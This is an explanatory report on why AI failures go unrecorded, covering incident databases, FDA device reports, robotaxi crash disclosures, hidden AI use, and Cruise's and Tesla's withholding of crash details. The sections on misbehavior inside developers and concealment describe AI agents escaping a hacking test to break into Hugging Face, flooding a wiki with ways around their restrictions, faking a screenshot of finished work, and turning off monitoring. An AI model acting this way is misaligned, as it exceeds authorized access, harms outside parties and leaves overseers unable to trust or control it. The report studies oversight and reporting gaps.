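Because official reports are confidential or don't yet exist, most published statistics on AI incidents come from two other sources. The first is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit links to published accounts, and its editors decide whether each account describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, then group accounts of the same event. The second is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is largely automated. Its software searches news articles worldwide, classifies those that seem to describe AI causing or nearly causing harm, and groups them by event.

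Both databases have a much lower bar than the state laws, since an allegation can be enough and neither database requires an injury. They are good at showing the variety of things that go wrong, but an event usually has to become a news story before it is recorded. Someone affected has to know that AI was involved and tell a journalist, and an editor has to find the story interesting. A case of a chatbot giving one person bizarre advice can meet these conditions more easily than a case of a benefits program underpaying thousands of people by a few dollars each.

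Editors also have to decide what counts as one event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds are inherently ambiguous to index. For instance, if scammers post 500 fake videos of the same politician, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 500.

There is no complete list of AI failures in general against which to measure how selective these databases are, but robotaxis allow a rough check. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents of all kinds in 2024. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports on automated vehicles a year. The two figures are for different years, but even if all 233 incidents had been robotaxi crashes, they would equal only about 4% of the reports NHTSA expects. Many of those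 crashes are light bumps that the automated car did not cause, and an editor might rightly leave them out, so the comparison does not show how many events the database should contain.

Researchers have measured news selection more precisely for natural disasters, which have independent records. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 disasters and their coverage on US television. They estimated that for every person killed by a volcano, a food shortage would have to kill nearly 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage. Coverage of AI may be less skewed, but the result shows how poorly news coverage can track the amount of harm.

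Overlap between databases could provide another estimate. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both:

estimated total = (events in first database × events in second database) ÷ events in both

If one database had 200 events from a given year, another had 300, and 60 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 1,000 events, of which the two databases together contained 440. The method assumes that being in one database does not make an event more likely to be in the other. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption, because famous failures appear in both and obscure ones in neither. The estimate would then be too low, perhaps by a lot. Comparing a news database with complaints to a regulator would work better.

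### Medical devices and the problem of attribution

Medicine has an older reporting system that doesn't depend on the news. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of medical device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must generally report within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This rule covers some near misses, which California's law mostly excludes. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors can choose whether to report.

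Even so, it is often unclear from the reports whether AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports on devices that use AI and judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell, so the share potentially related to the AI could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. A count of reports about AI devices can therefore include failures that the AI did not cause, such as a broken cable or a crashed screen.

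*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used the device made up only 7% but were about four times as likely to involve harm. These figures don't show how often the algorithms themselves fail, because some of those failures are hard to notice. Staff can see that an image is blurred or that a device has rejected it. But if the algorithm misses a tumor in a clear image and the radiologist misses it too, the result looks like any other late diagnosis, and nobody has an obvious reason to report the device.

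To find such errors, a hospital would have to review the AI's output after learning the patient's true diagnosis, because it rarely has the independent specialist assessments that the radiologists' experiments relied on.

### When the count goes up

The 233 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2024 were 56% more than in 2023. A yearly count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × failures per use × share of failures recorded

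If AI use doubled in that time and the share of failures recorded stayed the same, failures per use would have fallen by 22%, even though the count rose by 56%. A 56% growth in use would explain the whole rise with no change in the failure rate. The count could also rise without any more failures if more journalists covered AI or more volunteers submitted articles.

Changes in reporting rules can also change official counts when safety hasn't changed. After NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor robotaxi crashes in 2025, reports per mile could fall without the cars becoming safer. The number of critical safety incidents on record in the United States may rise in 2027 simply because two more states will start collecting reports, and one event could appear in all three states' records.

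A count still gives a minimum number of failures if the individual cases are real, and even one well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen. A sudden cluster of similar reports about one product is good reason to look for a correlated failure. Trends are more informative when the definition and monitoring stay fixed, the amount of use is known, and the harm is too severe to overlook.

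A developer that cuts back its monitoring can record fewer failures even while its models misbehave more, so a falling count needs to be interpreted as carefully as a rising one. Police reports and insurance claims could reveal robotaxi failures that the developer missed, but there may be no other record of misbehavior that occurs only on a company's own computers.

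## Which kinds of AI misbehavior escape notice?

Six kinds of AI failure are especially likely to go unrecorded or to be recorded as a person's failure: misbehavior inside a developer's own systems, near misses, deliberate concealment by a model, harms visible only in aggregate, fluent errors that nobody checks, and errors in work whose authors don't say they used AI. Sometimes nobody sees the failure, but often somebody sees a sign of it and doesn't realize what it means or has no reason to report it.

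### Misbehavior inside a developer's own systems

Before a developer releases a model, usually only its own staff can see what the model does, and they may test it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running such a test to measure how well its models could hack. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The table traces what people noticed, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

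| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to unusual activity by agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
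| July 4–5 | An internal service failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in, without knowing whose it was | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another security alert at OpenAI pointed to the same test | OpenAI began stopping the test, connected it to the breach on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21 |

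OpenAI's staff therefore noticed something wrong three times before the breach, which took place between July 11 and 13. One team saw the odd behavior, on-call staff the network activity, and security staff the damaged service, but they did not connect these signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that people inside the company did not yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access implied.

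The signs look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. Real misbehavior is also easy to miss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be hacking something and people can explain away an alert about it. Even so, OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days without knowing about the test. After its team's observation in late May, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to connect its agents to an attack. A victim has a strong reason to investigate strange activity, but a developer may see it as a flaw in an experiment.

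The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report instead says that its own alert on July 19 led it to contact Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI might have found the link without the announcement, because its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

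Better monitoring could have revealed the problem earlier. OpenAI later ran its products' automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The company had not used the system on this test, so it was monitoring its public products more closely than a more capable model in the laboratory.

### Why state law may not have required a report

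California's law on the most capable AI models was in force in July, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The agents did not physically hurt anyone, so only the reporting category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and it is unclear whether the incident met all its conditions.

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but that was not necessarily deception. They may simply have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the incident in July, OpenAI had not said whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

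The law also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED took this to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. They point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company.

The model's conduct must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law is meant to address. OpenAI's August report offers more support for finding such a risk. In it, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and warns that criminals will deliberately use such groups. Still, a new hacking ability does not by itself show that a catastrophe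 has become materially more likely.

State officials concluded that the incident fell below the threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attorney general's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, so the courts may never have to decide whether OpenAI should have filed an incident report.

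If the law had applied, someone would also have had to decide when OpenAI "discovered" that it had lost control of its agents. A team had seen some of the behavior in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to Hugging Face until July 20. A 15-day deadline would have expired in June if counted from the May observations, or in August if counted from July 20.

The gap in the law did the public little harm in this case, because Hugging Face announced the breach and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. The gap matters more when there is no victim to announce the incident. According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

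If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about. The incidents may vary a lot in severity, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all of them. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. If so, other labs have probably had incidents too, but when KQED covered the intrusion in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment.

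### Near misses without a victim

Near misses rarely become public because nobody has a loss to report. The people who see one may simply be relieved, and a developer may treat it as an interesting result. Yet a near miss can involve the same fault as a later disaster. In May, more than six weeks before the breach, agents in separate OpenAI training runs used Hugging Face's site without authorization. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events were connected, but the earlier one was a warning that agents might access the site without permission.

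The best-documented case is what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". OpenAI's agents began writing on outside websites on May 24, 2026, and left about 18,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Roughly 17,000 of these were on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to share answers to tasks and ways to get around their restrictions.

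A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on June 21, and the posting stopped the next day. The public did not learn about the episode until September, more than ten weeks later, when outside researchers published a report. OpenAI then confirmed the episode and said it had treated the behavior as a research matter, not a security incident.

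The moderator had to clean up the site, but the episode did far less damage than it might have. It also shows that a conspicuous failure can still go unattributed. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", but the moderator could not rule out that somebody had just made that name up.

The wiki's edit history eventually revealed what had happened, because it preserved pages the moderator had deleted. OpenAI could not have edited that history, and nobody had to ask the company for access to it. Agents' activity on OpenAI's own computers leaves no such record outside the company, so outsiders would learn about similar near misses there only through a reporting rule or an independent inspector.

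Existing rules would probably not have required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly count as a security breach or a serious harm under the European code of practice. In September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behavior.

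### Concealment by a model

Misbehavior is harder to notice, even for people looking for it, when the model hides it. Much oversight relies on visible warning signs or on the model's own account of its work, and both become unreliable if the model misrepresents what it did. Arnold and Llerena mention a case found by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model asked to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version, and someone who looked only at the screenshot would have recorded a success.

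Boone reports that, according to the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If monitoring is off, a failure goes unrecorded whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

Outside inspectors can look for misbehavior that a developer has missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI will act against their developers' intentions.

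Whoever does the checking, reading a random sample of the agents' sessions helps, because a session's chance of review then doesn't depend on whether it looks suspicious. If a model misbehaves in 50 sessions and reviewers read a random 1% of all sessions, the chance that they read at least one of the 50 is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Reading 5% of sessions would raise the chance to 92%. But reviewers may still not recognize misbehavior when they read it if the record contains only the model's own description of its work. They need separate evidence that the model could not alter, such as logs kept on another system or the finished product.

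Developers can also find more in old records as they learn what to look for. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of past training and test runs, using monitors it had improved based on what it knew about the incident. Such reviews are possible only if a company keeps its records long enough.

### Harms visible only in aggregate

Some harms are impossible to recognize from a single case, however carefully someone examines it. If software is slightly too likely to reject people from one group, each decision may look reasonable on its own. Finding the error requires collecting many decisions and comparing them.

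*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that software that helped choose US patients for extra medical care underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of greater need. The predictions were misleading because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

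At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the disparity. The researchers found it by comparing the scores and medical records of almost 50,000 people.

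Smaller effects can take more data to detect than any single user of the software has. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,800 qualified applicants of each sex. A company with 200 applicants a year would need decades to collect that many. The vendor might have enough within weeks if it pooled its customers' data, but it has less reason to look than the women do. It would also have to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers seldom find that out.

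Chatbots could also cause aggregate harm, for instance by making many users slightly more anxious. OpenAI describes one way to look for such effects. AI judges search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain the change, and group the cases by theme. This could reveal problems that no individual user would complain about, but it would probably miss harms that people enjoy, such as flattery that makes them overconfident.

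### Fluent errors that nobody checks

Language models can write false statements as smoothly as true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Invented references are among the easiest of these errors to measure. A made-up citation has plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal, and most readers never look it up.

A journal questioned a reference in a paper by the team of Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University who develops AI for healthcare. The source did not exist; an AI tool Topaz had used to polish the paper had inserted it. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues then checked 97 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers.

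| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Fabricated references are still rare, but the share of papers containing them rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Not all of them came from AI, since people invented references before chatbots existed. AI is the most likely cause of most of the increase, though fraudulent papers written by people may account for some of it.

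Publishers had retracted fewer than 50 of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Retraction may be too harsh for one bad reference in an otherwise sound paper, and most of these papers had only one or two. But Bove also reports that few journals had identified the errors at all. Peer reviewers may not help much, since another study found that more than half of researchers probably use AI tools when reviewing papers.

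Invented citations seem more likely to be caught in court filings than in scientific papers. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin has cataloged 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material, and new cases have gone from two or three a month to about five a day. Lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases their opponents cite, because a fake one can discredit the other side, while a scientist who cites a paper for background has no opponent to check it. The growing catalog therefore partly reflects this checking, and does not show that lawyers make more such errors than scientists.

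References to nonexistent sources are fairly easy to catch because software can look up every reference before a journal publishes a paper. Real references that don't support the claims attached to them are harder to catch. Topaz's audit counted only nonexistent sources, so its count is a minimum for AI errors in references. An editor could get a fuller count by having specialists read a few hundred randomly chosen references.

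### Errors in work that hides its use of AI

People who find a mistake may blame the wrong source if they don't know AI was involved. According to Bove, the New York Times identified more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotes in a book by Steven Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used AI tools, so readers could trace the errors to their likely source. Without that disclosure, they might have attributed the quotes to his carelessness or fraud.

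People who use AI have a good reason not to mention it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on disclosing AI use, covering several kinds of work and groups including professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. In every experiment, those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. In one, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor admitted grading with AI.

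The penalty did not depend on how people worded the disclosure or on whether a rule required it. It was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute it mainly to AI use seeming less legitimate, and found that dislike of algorithms did not fully explain it. Some loss of trust may be reasonable, because readers can learn from a disclosure that the author put in less work than they had assumed.

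Participants lost even more trust in someone if a third party revealed the AI use. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if they expect to be caught. Hiding AI use preserves more trust on average when:

chance of exposure < trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost through exposure

Suppose that exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does. Someone who cares only about being trusted would then do better to stay quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. For a routine email or report, that chance is probably much lower.

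Surveys suggest that many workers hide their use of AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These figures are self-reported, and someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it in a survey. Hidden use also includes harmless cases, such as asking a chatbot to fix a sentence.

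Comparing detected use with disclosed use avoids some of these problems. Bove cites a study by a US medical journal in which 36% of papers contained AI-generated text, but only 9% of researchers disclosed it when the journal asked. If the 9% is a share of all the papers, researchers did not disclose the AI text in three-quarters of the papers that contained it. AI text detection is imperfect, so the true share could be higher or lower.

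These figures can show how AI errors turn into recorded human ones. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 360 contain AI text and 90 disclose it. Suppose that the AI introduces an error into 10% of the papers it helped with, and that people introduce errors of their own into 5% of all papers. An auditor who finds every error, but relies on the disclosures to decide who made it, would record:

| Source of error | True errors | Recorded errors |
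|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 | 9 |
| People | 50 | 77 |

The auditor finds every error but records 27 of the AI's errors as human errors. People then appear to make more than eight times as many errors as the AI, when they really make about 1.4 times as many. The human error baseline also becomes too high, so a new AI system could look better than people partly because the human record includes another AI's mistakes.

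Keeping drafts and software logs would reveal much of this. A journal or employer that found an error could check the document's history to see where the error came from, without relying on the author's memory or honesty. But if people know an admission will count against them, they may work in a tool that keeps no history.

### Which gaps come from unequal scrutiny?

Some of these failures would escape notice even if people treated AI and human errors alike, because the evidence is scattered, hidden or hard to check. The last column of the table is a judgment about how much of each problem would remain in that case.

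| Kind of failure | Why people miss it | What would reveal it | Under equal scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior inside a developer | Only the developer can see it, and tests make it look normal | Monitoring of tests, outside inspectors, reports from victims | Partly remains |
| Near misses | Nobody has a loss to report | Records held by outsiders, a duty to report | Mostly remains |
| Concealment by a model | The usual warning signs are missing or false | Random checks against records the model cannot alter | Mostly remains |
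| Harms visible only in aggregate | Each case looks reasonable | Pooled data that allows groups to be compared | Mostly remains |
| Fluent errors | Checking takes longer than reading | Automatic lookups, audits of random samples | Mostly remains |
| Undisclosed AI work | Admitting AI use costs trust | Drafts and software logs | Much of it would disappear |

Near misses, aggregate harms and unchecked references all have close human equivalents. Hospital staff leave most patient harm out of their incident reports, a biased manager's decisions can each look reasonable, and scholars rarely look up each other's citations. Software can be easier to test for bias than a manager, because an auditor can run it on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in sex. People also conceal misconduct, but a company can interview an employee's colleagues and may have no equivalent for an AI agent that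 works alone.

Reliance on AI can still widen some of these gaps. A reader who trusts a polished chatbot answer may check it less than a colleague's rough notes, much as the Greek teachers deferred to a harsh grade when they thought an AI had given it. But the invented references got past editors and reviewers who mostly assumed that a person had written the paper. They failed to check because scholars ordinarily trust each other, not because they were especially lenient toward AI.

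Scrutiny of AI misbehavior inside developers is more mixed. If a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face as the AI agents did, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED. It would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions. An OpenAI employee who tried to break out of a restricted network might have been suspended after the June alert, but staff let the agents' test continue. The agents got too little scrutiny while they could still have been stopped. Once the public knew that AI agents were responsible, however, the intrusion led to detailed technical reports, an independent investigation and a state lawsuit, which is more scrutiny than most corporate hacks receive.

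Undisclosed AI work depends most directly on unequal scrutiny, because the penalty for admitting AI use gives people a reason to hide it. Some would hide it anyway, to get credit for work they did not do or to get around an employer's ban. But harsher reactions to disclosed AI use would lead more of the others to hide it, so more AI errors would be recorded as human ones even if the AI made no more mistakes.

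## Do companies hide failures when scrutiny is heavy?

The bad publicity that comes with heavy scrutiny gives companies a motive to hide failures, but inspections and penalties for lying can make hiding them too risky. The robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports while its executives felt besieged by the press, and Tesla keeps the details of thousands of crashes from the public. Nobody can count the failures that companies have successfully hidden, so the best evidence that publicity distorts records comes from heart surgery.

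### When hiding pays

Suppose a company knows about a failure that outsiders have not noticed. Disclosing it would cost the company an amount D in lost customers, lawsuits and delays. If the company stays quiet, outsiders will find out with probability p, and it will then pay D plus a further penalty F for having hidden the failure. Hiding costs p × (D + F) on average, so it is cheaper than disclosure when:

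p < D ÷ (D + F)

Workers who hide their use of AI face the same trade-off. The table shows how the threshold moves.

| Cost of disclosure (D) | Extra penalty for hiding (F) | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 60 | 25% |

The second row differs from the first only in that admitting a failure hurts the company twice as much. A company with a 60% chance of being caught would disclose the failure in the first row but hide it in the second. In the third row, a larger penalty for hiding makes companies more willing to disclose than they were in the first.

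In practice, scrutiny usually changes several of these quantities at once. A newspaper that assigns a reporter to robotaxis makes each admitted crash more embarrassing, but the reporter may also uncover crashes that a company kept quiet. Suppose that D rises from 10 to 20, F stays at 10, and the chance of exposure rises from 40% to 70%. The company would now disclose a failure that it would have hidden before the reporter arrived. Scrutiny is therefore most likely to cause hiding where public anger is strong but outsiders cannot investigate, as with AI misbehavior on a developer's own computers.

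Modest fines do little to encourage companies to report failures when disclosure is expensive. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. If a developer expected disclosure to cost $20 million, and being caught hiding the incident to cost the same plus the fine, it would save money on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above about 95%.

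In the model, the company already knows about the failure and acts as a single calculating person. In practice, a company can avoid finding out about a failure, and a few tired employees may decide what to say within hours, with their own jobs at stake.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

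The best account of the next few days comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, hired to investigate. The firm says it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The first news articles blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the other driver. Within minutes, Cruise had a video that disproved this, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. "We are under siege," one of them wrote that night. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage, its highest spike for any incident.

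At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials that day. The table shows what information each audience received.

| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A short video that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging on October 3, according to Cruise's staff |
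| NHTSA | A briefing on October 3 in which nobody mentioned the dragging and the video failed to play fully, then a copy of the full video later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing on October 3; the DMV says Cruise did not show or mention the dragging, while Cruise's staff say they tried to play the full video |
| California Public Utilities Commission | The full video on October 19, two weeks after the agency had asked for information |

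Cruise's staff said they meant to let the video "speak for itself". But the company's first written report to NHTSA, which was required to describe what happened after the crash, also omitted the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report only after General Motors urged it to.

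Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients. However, a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial, and Cruise's agreement allowed prosecutors to drop the case if it met the terms for three years. Smith considers it clearer that Cruise deceived the public than that it deceived regulators. Cruise decided not to correct its first public statement after it knew the statement was misleading.

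Cruise paid three penalties, which Hope (2024), in *Cruise Fined Another $500K for Filing False Crash Report*, lists together:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 as a criminal fine
- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission

Cruise's penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission asked it to explain why it should not pay more.

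Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which came to about $2.1 million. The DMV suspended the permit on October 24, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. It is unclear how much of this was a penalty for hiding the dragging, because the DMV accused Cruise of withholding information but also considered its cars a danger to the public. Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had given an honest account.

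The model explains Cruise's behavior poorly. Hiding the dragging from regulators was almost certain to fail, because several agencies had seen the full video and NHTSA had its own copy. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. A company weighing its chances carefully would have told everyone on the first morning. The internal messages suggest that executives were so preoccupied with unfair coverage that they neglected what regulators needed to know. Heavy scrutiny probably contributed, but Quinn Emanuel also blames poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

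Smith also objects to the usual summary of the case, that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, because it omits the human driver who hit her first and drove away. Police judged that driver most at fault. Cruise's complaint about the coverage was therefore fair, even though the company responded unreasonably.

### Tesla's blacked-out reports

Tesla has withheld much more information than Cruise did, but by legal means. It files the crash reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires and asks the agency to keep parts of them confidential. NHTSA can read the full reports, but the public sees a notice in place of the description of the crash. A company that withholds information with permission faces no extra penalty if the facts come out, so F is zero. The model's threshold then rises to 100%, which means that withholding leaves the company better off unless exposure is certain.

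For almost a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that hid its account of every crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 accounts, of crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026. The following counts group the crashes by what happened.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
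| Tesla's software drove the car into a stationary object, such as a pole or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote human operator drove the car into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 |
| The car hit a curb after a tire was punctured | 1 |

Electrek, which has often criticized Tesla's secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault. The counts support this, though the two crashes under remote operators were still failures of Tesla's service. Tesla also wrote the crash accounts itself, and Jang's study of crash reports suggests that companies can describe crashes in ways that obscure their own car's role.

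Withholding crash details probably hurt Tesla. NHTSA still published that each crash had occurred, so reporters could count the crashes but not explain them. In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. Readers could not know that in many of these crashes, the Tesla was bumped from behind while standing still.

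It also made some human errors look like machine errors. Other robotaxi companies' remote staff usually advise the software instead of driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla's can take over, and in both released cases the operator crashed after the software got stuck. Electrek (2026) reported that later federal data included a third crash under a remote operator, in Houston. Tesla does not say how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

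Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla had withheld the account of what happened in 99.9% of its nearly 4,000 reports on crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance systems that require an attentive human driver. Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the industry's total for such systems. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of their accounts.

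Some details remain visible, including the month, city, vehicle model and time. By October 2026, Electrek had used these to match Tesla's reports to nine fatal crashes that police and local news had described as ordinary ones. In Moraine, Ohio, for example, a vehicle killed a motorcyclist at an intersection. News outlets called it a sedan, but the federal report shows it was a Tesla Model X with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases in November.

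These 12 deaths do not prove that the software was at fault. A drunk or distracted driver can cause a crash while the system is engaged, and the system counts as engaged if it was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. But the crashes were attributed to people in the public record before anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA could consider the software's role. With the full accounts, researchers could identify the cases in which the car made the mistake.

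### Is competition a good enough reason?

Tesla says it withholds crash information to protect its business. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA, Tesla argued that releasing data on eight incidents would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. When the Washington Post sued NHTSA for driver-assistance data, Tesla argued that rivals could use it to work out how many crashes each version of its software had been involved in, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

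In 2026, a federal judge found that accounts of Tesla crashes and the cars' hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm for data on whether a car was operating where its system was designed to work.

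The ruling means that Tesla's reason is legally more than a pretext. Disclosing software versions could well help a rival's engineers see which updates had worked. The argument is weaker for plain accounts of crashes, because competitors publish theirs and stay in business. Harm from competition is also hard to separate from harm to reputation. For example, a count of crashes per software version would interest rivals, but it would interest car buyers even more, and losing those buyers is an ordinary result of disclosing a poor record.

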